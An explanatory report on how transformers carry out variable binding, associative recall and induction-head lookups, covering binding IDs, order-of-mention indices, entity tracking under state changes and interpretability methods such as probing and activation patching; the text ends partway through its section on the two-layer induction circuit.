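# Binding, induction heads and parity: whether single symbolic skills in transformers combine into reasoning

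## Background: how researchers look inside a transformer, and from which end they start

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions fit the training text. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure the trained network uses to get from a question to an answer, which no programmer wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

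Some of this research studies symbolic reasoning, which means deriving an answer by rules that apply whatever the symbols are, as in algebra, logic or running a program. Researchers start from one of two ends. Some take a single atomic skill, a symbolic operation that a study treats as one unit, and explain how a network carries it out. The best-studied skills are variable binding (linking a name to a value within one text, so that the name can retrieve the value), associative recall (producing the item paired with a given key earlier in the text) and parity (determining whether a bit string has an even or odd number of ones). Other researchers start from a task that needs several skills and divide the network's computation into parts. Whether separate explanations of the skills add up to an explanation of reasoning is an open question, because reasoning also needs composition, in which the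 result of one skill becomes the input of another.

### A question that needs all three skills

A small puzzle shows how the skills depend on each other. It is an illustration, not an item from an experiment.

> x = 1, y = x, z = 0. Is the number of variables equal to 1 even or odd?

Binding links x to 1 and z to 0 for this text only, since the next text may set x to 0. Recall handles "y = x" by using x as the key to retrieve the 1 paired with it earlier, so y is also 1. Parity then checks whether the number of ones among the values 1, 1 and 0 is even. There are two ones, so the answer is "even".

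Recall can only retrieve what binding has stored, and errors in either step carry over into the parity calculation. If the lookup fails and y counts as 0, only one variable equals 1 and the answer changes to "odd". If two values are wrong, the errors cancel and the answer is right, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the earlier steps were correct.

Researchers have divided such problems into similar parts. *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?* (2023) lists assignment (a=2), arithmetic (1+2) and reference (a=?) as the minimum that typical symbolic reasoning requires. In this report, assignment and reference correspond to binding and recall, and arithmetic is replaced by parity, a kind of addition in which 1 + 1 gives 0.

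### From tokens to a prediction

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to every vector. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a fairly small network of this kind, with 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for the token at position *i* in layer *l* as

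$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the vector, *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *f* is the contribution of its MLP (both explained below). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the sum and do not replace it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones, unless a later layer happens to cancel it. Wu and colleagues compare the stream to the addressable memory of a computer: different heads can write to and read from different subspaces of the same vector.

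Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. A layer usually has several attention heads working side by side, and the framework of Elhage and colleagues separates two questions about each of them: where it reads from, and what it copies. For the first, the head computes a query vector *q* at the current position and a key vector *k* at every position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. For the second, the head computes a value vector *v* at each position and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

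$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Another learned matrix converts the output so that the head can add it to the residual stream. The sum excludes later positions, so information flows only from left to right.

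A head at the second x in the puzzle, the one in "y = x", could put nearly all its weight on the earlier 1 and copy it, making the value of y available at that position. But the token "1" starts out as the same vector whichever variable it belongs to, so the head can pick the right number only if an earlier layer has already left some trace of the name x at the position of the 1. Even this one lookup therefore takes two steps in sequence, as well as routing, which means moving the right intermediate result to the place where the next operation reads it.

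The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums with variables and found that attention fetched the numbers and the MLP added them. A network might solve the puzzle in a similar way, with attention gathering 1, 1 and 0 at the last position and an MLP turning them into "even", but the architecture doesn't require this.

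After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Answering at once or writing the steps down

A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, and it produces one token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a pass can perform only a limited number of operations that each depend on the one before. A network can get round this limit with chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate steps as ordinary text and each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass. For the puzzle, it might write "y is 1, so x and y equal 1, which makes two" before answering "even".

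The benefit of writing out intermediate steps is clearest in very small networks. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can find paths through a tree, even when it must first work back from the goal and then reverse the route, if it writes out the path step by step. A deeper network can do some of these steps without writing them out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a transformer that climbs several edges of a tree in one forward pass because heads in consecutive layers each move the information up one level.

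In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that written reasoning steps act as an external working memory, so any order that researchers find around them may come from the writing rather than the network. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore had their models give the truth value immediately after the question.

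### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations, which are its internal values. To probe for y in the puzzle, researchers would record the residual stream at the end of "y = x" for thousands of similar prompts and train a classifier to separate the cases with y = 1 from those with y = 0. If it fails on layer 2 and succeeds on layer 5, the lookup probably happens between them. Exoo and colleagues found that their probes could predict the network's output after the last MLP but not before it, which fits the view that the MLP does the adding.

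A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Even evidence that the information is present can be unreliable, because a classifier with enough freedom can learn the task by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Better baselines and simpler probes reduce this problem, but researchers have to intervene on the network to establish that it uses the information.

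In ablation, the crudest intervention, researchers remove the contribution of one component, such as an attention head, and check whether the behaviour breaks. If it does, the network needed that component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, lists ablation among the main evidence on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In a small network without MLPs, removing these heads damages in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

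Researchers who remove a component's output must choose what to replace it with. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the network met in training, so the output may break because the next layer receives unfamiliar input, regardless of what the component was doing. The component's average activation is a milder choice, but Rai and colleagues give a simple case where it fails too. If the activations lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. The safest replacement is the component's activation on another real input.

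That is the idea behind activation patching. Rai and colleagues describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network gets "The capital city of France is" and answers "Paris". The researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it gets the same sentence with Italy and answers "Rome". They store these activations as well.
3. In the patched run, the network gets one of the two prompts again, but the researchers overwrite one activation with its value from the other run.

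Pasting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for "Paris". The reverse, pasting a clean value into the corrupted run, tests whether the component is enough, at least in part, to restore "Paris". Researchers usually measure the difference between the two answers' logits, which doesn't change when a component raises both equally.

The puzzle shows why researchers need to choose the corrupted prompt carefully. If the corrupted prompt sets x to 0, then y is 0 too and no variable equals 1. The answer is still "even", because zero is even, so comparing the two outputs reveals nothing. Researchers can then rerun the original prompt and overwrite only the activation at the end of "y = x" with its value from the corrupted run. If the network keeps the value of y there and counts from it, it now has x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0, and it should answer "odd", which neither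 prompt produces on its own.

If the answer stays "even", the network may store y somewhere else, or it may not use y at all. Since y always equals x, together they contribute either no ones or two ones, so z alone determines the parity. A network using this shortcut would correctly answer every puzzle of this form without looking anything up.

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment of this type. One of their programs contained the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the network had to give the value of z. They copied the program, replaced the 8 with a different number, and pasted activations from the copy's run into the original run, one position and one layer at a time. If a patch raised the score of the new number, that position carried the value at that layer. The effective patches were at the right-hand sides of the three assignments and at the z and the colon of the final query. Tracking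 these positions from layer to layer shows the route that the 8 takes through the network.

With enough patches, researchers can find a circuit, a subset of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The logic study *A Implies B* (2024), by Hong and colleagues at Purdue University and Google Research, tests its circuits in two ways. Replacing the activations of components inside the circuit should change the answer, and replacing everything outside it should leave the answer mostly unchanged.

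Knowing where a computation happens does not tell us what the computation is. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies stop at the location. Their example is factual recall. Researchers had located facts in the middle MLP layers of a language model, which made those layers seem a natural place to edit the facts, but later experiments found that success in locating a fact did not carry over to editing it.

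### Three meanings of "bottom-up" and "top-down"

Researchers describe their work as bottom-up or top-down all the time, but they use the pair for at least three different contrasts.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) distinguish bottom-up from top-down research by its unit of analysis. Bottom-up research explains a network through its neurons and circuits, while top-down research studies representations, the patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Their work is top-down. For instance, they look for the pattern that goes with honesty and then strengthen or weaken it, without asking which heads produce it. They doubt that circuits can ever explain a network completely, because some networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers. That evidence doesn't seem strong enough for the conclusion, since a network with several circuits for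 the same job would also survive the deletion.

Studies also differ in the order of work. For Vilas and colleagues, a top-down study begins with a hypothesis about the steps and looks for components that match it, while a bottom-up study begins by observing and perturbing components and builds its theory from the results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the terms in the same way, with top-down work starting from a candidate algorithm and bottom-up work starting from a circuit. A top-down hypothesis can fit the data even though the network does something else that produces the same observations. Bottom-up work also relies on assumptions, because researchers must choose which components to perturb and which behaviour to measure, and Vilas and colleagues think these choices do more harm when they are left unstated. Sun and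 Toneva also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that neither order leads to a unique explanation, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

From here on, "bottom-up" and "top-down" refer only to a study's scope, the contrast that matters most for symbolic skills. A bottom-up study isolates one atomic skill and explains its mechanism, as a building block for explaining larger tasks. A top-down study starts from a task that needs several skills and divides the network's computation into parts.

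A study can be top-down by one of the three contrasts and bottom-up by another. *A Implies B* tests language models on problems with two rules and three facts, such as "A or B implies C; D implies E; A is true, B is false, D is true; what is the truth value of C?" The model has to find the relevant rule and facts and draw the conclusion, so the study is top-down in scope. It is bottom-up in Zou and colleagues' vocabulary because its units are attention heads and circuits. Its order of work is also mostly bottom-up, because Hong and colleagues first searched for heads that affected the answer and then worked out what each one did. However, they started with a hypothesis, since they designed their prompt pairs around an expected sequence of steps.

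Exoo and colleagues combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches differently. Earlier research had found that networks do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) with wave-shaped patterns in their neurons. Exoo and colleagues wrote down the formula for those waves, checked their own network against it and found a near-perfect match. Their work was top-down in starting from a hypothesis, but bottom-up in studying individual neurons. Rai and colleagues, who class mechanistic interpretability as a whole as bottom-up, concede that the boundary between the two approaches is often blurred in practice.

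### The case for each direction

Researchers who start from one skill want explanations precise enough to be proved false. In a small network with a made-up task, they know the right intermediate value at every step, control the training data, and can test a proposed mechanism on examples that would reveal any error in it. Exoo and colleagues give a reason to expect such mechanisms to matter beyond the toy setting. They compare a small mechanism to a short valid program, which works on any input, and argue that a network can generalise reliably if it solves hard tasks by combining such mechanisms.

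This work is worthwhile only if the same mechanisms appear in other networks, a property researchers call universality. Without it, as Rai and colleagues note, every network needs its own investigation for every task. The evidence so far is mixed. Sun and Toneva developed a score for whether two networks solve a task in the same way, and applied it to sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They compared models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. On this task, a small model can stand in for a larger one from the same family but apparently not for a model from another family. Size can still matter, since the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in models with more layers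 and MLPs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Researchers who start from a whole task care about computation that appears only when the parts work together. Zou and colleagues take their motto from the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which holds that one cannot explain complex phenomena from the bottom up alone. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues argue more practically that a task that only requires copying part of the input teaches little about reasoning, while general maths word problems vary in too many ways to change one thing at a time. Their logic problems are meant to fall between the two. Chen and colleagues also want to know how a model organises its reasoning as a whole, not only which components it needs.

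Two other findings support this side. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from known primitives such as induction heads and reports an architecture that combines several mechanisms, including heads that perform induction over abstract variables instead of particular words. A study of literal copying could easily miss those heads. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic and found that they often learned the subskills in parallel or in the reverse of the natural order, for example the higher digits of a sum before the lower ones. A network may therefore not learn a task in the parts a person would divide it into.

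Vilas and colleagues recommend working from both ends at once, because in neuroscience ambitious programmes of both kinds promised more than they delivered. Their advice is about the order of work, but it also applies to scope. In the puzzle about x, y and z, a study of binding could establish exactly how a network ties x to 1 without showing whether the network uses that value in its answer. A researcher who starts from the full question could discover the shortcut through z, but would need the exact methods of the single-skill studies to show how the network carries it out.

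## Variable binding: how a network ties a name to a value

Researchers long thought that binding a name to a value was hard for neural networks, and *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives two reasons. The first is ambiguity. If a network has separate units for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple next to a green pear activates the same four units as a green apple next to a red pear, so the activity doesn't record which colour belongs to which fruit. Frank Rosenblatt described a simple form of this problem in 1961, and later writers named it the superposition catastrophe. The second is routing. The architecture and weights of an ordinary network largely determine where information goes, and neither changes after training, whereas the right pairing changes with every text. Attention weakens the second reason because a head's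 attention weights depend on the text, but the network still has to mark which name goes with which value.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for such a mark in models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Their texts had sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", with a matching sentence about Bob and Thailand, and the question was which city one of them lives in. The model has to keep Alice with France and also know that the capital of France is Paris. Feng and Steinhardt call the names entities and the countries attributes. They explain the model's answers in four steps:

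1. The model gives each pair an abstract index, or binding ID: 0 for Alice and France, 1 for Bob and Thailand. The index would be the same for any other names and countries.
2. The activations at "Alice" encode both the name and the index 0.
3. The activations at "France" encode both the country and the index 0.
4. When the question mentions Alice, the model retrieves the attribute whose index matches hers.

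They also propose that the model encodes the index in the simplest possible way, by adding a vector for it to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the activation at entity *e* with index *k*, $f_E(e)$ is the part that depends on the entity, and $b_E(k)$ is the binding vector, which depends only on the index. The equation for an attribute *a* has the same form. The example therefore has four activations of interest:

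$$\begin{aligned} \text{Alice: } & f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0) & \qquad \text{France: } & f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) \\ \text{Bob: } & f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1) & \qquad \text{Thailand: } & f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) \end{aligned}$$

If we exchange $b_A(0)$ and $b_A(1)$ and change nothing else, France has index 1 and Thailand has index 0, so Alice's index matches Thailand's. The model should then answer "Bangkok", although the text still puts her in France.

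Feng and Steinhardt couldn't measure the binding vectors directly, because the model contains only the sums. But the exchange requires only the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. They estimated it by subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second, over 500 samples. The countries were random, so the parts that depend on the country cancel out. They added this difference at France and subtracted it at Thailand, and did the same for the names with a separate difference vector. The table gives the results for LLaMA-30B. Accuracy means agreement with the original text, after correcting for the model's general preference for later countries.

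| Binding vectors switched | Index of Alice, Bob | Index of France, Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Paris | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Bangkok | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bangkok | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Paris | 97% | 99% |

The row for both switches is the best evidence for a matching index. Accuracy went back up to at least 97%, whereas adding more vectors should have lowered it further if they had merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

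The model also uses the binding in later steps. In a harder version of the task, the question gives the favourite colour of one resident in each of several cities and asks for Elizabeth's. The model has to go from Elizabeth to France to Paris to the colour. LLaMA-65B scored 73% and 79% for the two people. Switching the vectors of only the names or only the countries cut these scores to between 24% and 28%, and switching both restored them to 71% and 77%. This is a small case of composition, since the later lookups used the binding that Feng and Steinhardt had edited.

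A model can use binding vectors other than the ones it produced. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two indices, which left the model guessing, with about 50% accuracy. They then added new vectors made by mixing known binding vectors, and accuracy recovered as long as the two new vectors were far enough apart. Vectors from one task also often worked in another. On the capitals task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, vectors from a task about favourite foods gave 80%, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random directions gave 31%.

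Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the two families. But on a multiple-choice task, the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu tied each answer letter directly to its option, without an abstract index.

### The index as order of mention

According to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, the indices 0 and 1 stand for order of mention inside the model. Each of their texts listed seven pairs, beginning for example with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with a question about what one of the boxes contained. They took the activations at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction corresponded to the order in which the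 text had introduced the boxes.

When Dai and colleagues moved the activation for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and further steps led to objects later in the list. A step did not always advance the answer by one object. In one example, two steps and three steps both gave "map", and four steps skipped the next object. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each index covers a range of values along the direction, so a step can land in the same range or jump over one.

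Order of mention is different from token position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler phrases of various lengths before the list, which moved every box to a later position but kept the order. The value along the direction stayed closely correlated with order and had almost no correlation with position. Consistent with this, when Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position signals so that the two names seemed to have swapped places, the answers barely changed, probably because the model had already written the index into the activations.

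However, the model seems to number things as they appear, whether or not the text relates them, so an order index isn't quite a record of binding. When Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the object and the box were unrelated ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the object's index still correlated strongly with the box's. This numbering can serve as binding when the first object belongs in the first box, the second in the second, and so on, but it has to be more flexible when one box holds several objects. In texts with seven objects in two, three or five boxes, related pairs still tended to lie closer together along the direction than arbitrary pairs. Dai and colleagues did not work out which components produce or use the index.

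*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) proposed a way for the model to use it, called the "lookback" mechanism. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes the mechanism as follows. An earlier token holds an address together with some content, and a later token holds a matching pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the content. This is a form of key lookup in which the key can be an abstract index instead of a word.

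Models that take both images and text also use order, in this case spatial order. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models rows or columns of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one. They patched the activation at the last token with its value from a run on a different image, where the question was about the third square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patches up to layer 19 had no effect. Patches in layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the third square in the original image, so the patched activation carried the square's position and not its colour. Patches from layer 23 on made the model name the colour from the other image. The model therefore identifies the square in question before it retrieves the colour.

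Most of the order information came from the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, and it was spread over the background as well as the objects. The language part of the model formed its own order index but relied on it less. Cui and colleagues corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers by amplifying the vision encoder's signal across whole photographs.

### Where order breaks down: many entities

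Many of the early experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of 20 and found that order determined the answer reliably only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, order explained only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the right one. The model seemed to encode position in the list only approximately.

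To find out what else the model used, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts in which three possible mechanisms lead to different answers. A short version looks like this:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

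They took the last token's activation just before the model retrieves its answer in the run on the other text, and pasted it into the run on the original text. If the activation encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the model should look up that name in the original text and answer "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism. If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". They call this the reflexive mechanism.

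The reflexive mechanism is useful because information flows only from left to right. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve Tim, and "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. Information about tea can't reach the activation at "Tim", so the model can't find him by searching for a name with tea attached to it. It needs an earlier step to set up a pointer to Tim.

The patch in this test may have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "cod", a word that didn't occur in the original text. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later, after retrieval, did. The earlier activation must have contained something that works only if the word is in the original text.

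Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one formula for the score of the candidate in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Order, the lexical mechanism and the reflexive mechanism point to the groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, respectively. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights *w* to the data. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of exactly one group. The order term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ is largest in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's own probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average. An exact order index alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as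 equally likely (0.50).

The test deliberately sets the mechanisms against each other, so that low score doesn't mean the model would get most ordinary questions wrong if it had only the order index. In a normal text all three mechanisms point to the same group, and the sharper signals can make up for a blurred one, though less well when the text is long. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and with 10,000 tokens of filler the order signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

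Rearranging a text may disrupt bindings less than lengthening it. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace for bindings. This subspace kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text, and steering the activations within it still changed the model's answers.

### How a network learns to follow assignments

All of these models had finished training, so the experiments can't show how binding develops. To study this, Wu and colleagues trained their 12-layer network from scratch. Each of its 500,000 programs had 16 assignments and a final query. Each assignment set a letter to a digit or to a variable defined earlier in the program, and the network had to give the value of the queried variable. Finding that value took one to four hops. A hop is one lookup in a chain where each result is the key for the next lookup. Other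 chains in the program were distractors, and some branched off the right one.

The network learned in three phases. Up to step 800, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network had learned to answer with the digit on line 1, or with the digit on line 2 if there is one. These shortcuts often work because a long chain usually starts near the top of the program. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy was above 90%. A second transition began around step 14,000. In the final phase, which Wu and colleagues date from step 34,000 to step 105,400, accuracy reached 99% and ended above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases.

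To find the heads responsible, Wu and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on one head at a time, using programs that the shortcuts can't solve. The first hop depended mainly on head 5 in layer 6 and partly on head 7 in layer 7. The second and third hops depended mainly on head 2 in layer 7, head 3 in layer 8 and head 4 in layer 9. Three heads in layer 11 then moved the value to the last token, where the network gives its answer. Head 3 in layer 8 took part in two hops, which suggests that the network uses similar representations at each link of the chain rather than a separate method for each.

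The names and the digits occupied different parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

This general mechanism developed on top of the line-1 shortcut, which remained in place. When the answer is on line 1 and at least two hops away, the digit goes straight to the last token at layer 1 instead of passing along the chain. This route was active throughout training, and the general mechanism overrides it only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The line-2 shortcut mattered only early in training.

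Because the network keeps the shortcut, it makes errors that the 99.9% figure doesn't reflect. Wu and colleagues tested the trained network on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It did well when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 or longer than 17 lines. The network failed on the easiest-looking cases because it was still using a rule that works only for programs of about the length it had trained on.

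The account of the general mechanism is also incomplete. In four-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the second assignment in the chain, yet the network answers correctly. It even does well on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer isn't on the first two lines. A 12-layer network can't resolve 13 hops at one per layer, so it must handle long chains some other way, perhaps by resolving several links in parallel.

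### Shared values and changed values

In the puzzle from the previous section, x and y both equal 1. Binding IDs can handle this because the two values are at different tokens and each has its own index. Such cases are common in the programs of Wu and colleagues, where every line like "q = b" gives two variables the same value. Feng and Steinhardt tested something close to this in language models, with sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Two statements shared a name, a country or a hobby, and the model had to give one of the terms that differed. Accuracy was 100%, and switching the binding vectors had the same effects as before. Shared words are therefore harmless, though the model can only guess when an index is shared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only distinct entities. A repeated value might be harder for their reflexive mechanism, because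 a pointer to the word "pie" is ambiguous if "pie" occurs twice.

Reassignment is a harder test. If a program sets x = 1 and later x = 0, the name x has appeared with two indices, and the binding ID account doesn't determine which one a query should use. A network could solve this by keeping a table of current values and overwriting the old entry. Wu and colleagues used linear probes at the end of each line to look for such a table in their network. The best probes recovered only 31% of the values of assigned variables and 9% of complete program states.

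Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, got a similar result from CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model. Their texts described the contents of seven boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved. At the last token before the answer, probes identified whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for each object's location, regardless of which box was queried, stayed below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the information it needs once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the world as it reads. A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, since the information could be in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

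Oh and Demberg support the same conclusion with interventions. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. The four Gemma and Llama models in the study appear to keep the original pairs and apply the swap when the question comes, rather than storing the sock with Box R when they read the instruction. For a question about Box R, they turn index 0 into index 1 and retrieve the sock from the place where the text first mentioned it. Patching the last token before the answer had a much stronger effect than patching the end of the swap instruction, as one would expect if the models compute the swap mostly at the end.

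In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads finds the right place by matching indices. When Oh and Demberg changed the index in the heads' query vectors, the heads switched their main attention to the other index in 47% of cases. Also changing the key vectors to match reduced this to 12%, close to the 6% for a random change. The two Llama models responded mainly to changes in the keys, and changing both queries and keys did not cancel the effect, so the models seem to implement the same strategy differently. The main experiments used a single swap, and it is uncertain how far the strategy extends to long sequences of changes.

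Removing an object causes more trouble. Tang and colleagues found that language models handle "remove the jar from Box 2" with a tag that suppresses the word "jar" everywhere, not only for Box 2. This works if the jar never comes up again, but if another box also contains a jar, the tag would tend to suppress the correct answer there too. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of error, confirmed them in the models' behaviour, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

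## Associative recall and induction heads: how a network looks up an earlier pair

A network that has tied a name to a value must still retrieve the value when the name appears again. Researchers study this retrieval on its own as associative recall. In the simplest version, the text is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 B", the answer is 3. The pairs change from text to text, so the network can't learn during training that B goes with 3.

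*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that this version is too easy for success on it to predict how well a model handles real language. Gated-convolution models, which replace attention with fixed filters that mix positions using less compute, solved it perfectly but did worse than transformers on ordinary text. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the text, such as the second "Rice" in an article that mentions Tim Rice twice.

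Arora and colleagues therefore defined multi-query associative recall. Whenever a token has appeared earlier in the text, the network must output the token that followed it there. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the queries A, C, F, E and B should give 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3, in one forward pass. Two-layer transformers with vectors of 64 numbers solved this at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The convolution models exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the text had tokens.

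An architecture capable of associative recall can still fail to learn it if the learning rate is wrong. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found that transformers learn recall across a wide range of learning rates, while recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary, learn it only within a very narrow range. With the right rate, a recurrent model called Mamba solved the task on long inputs where it had seemed to struggle.

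### The two-layer induction circuit

Given the text "A B … A", a transformer can look up the earlier pair and predict B using two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues discovered this pair of heads in 2021, in two-layer networks without MLPs.

1. At B, a head in the first layer puts its weight on the token just before it. This previous-token head writes a marked copy of A into the residual stream at B, which now contains both the identity of B and the information that A came before it.
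2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query from A. Its keys come from the marked copies, so the key at B matches.
3. The later head, which is the induction head proper, copies B to the current position and raises the logit of B.

Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ the one that converts its output. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the ordinary vectors for the two tokens, and $r_A$ the marked copy of A. Leaving out information about position, the vector at B after the first layer is $e_B + r_A$. The induction head then computes

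$$\text{score} = (W_Q\, e_A)\cdot\big(W_K (e_B + r_A)\big), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_O W_V (e_B + r_A)$$

The query and key matrices do the matching. They must respond to $r_A$ and not to $e_B$, because the search depends on the preceding token. The value and output matrices do the copying, so they must pass on $e_B$ without $r_A$. In the previous-token head, the query and key matrices match positions instead of tokens, and the value and output matrices turn $e_A$ into $r_A$.

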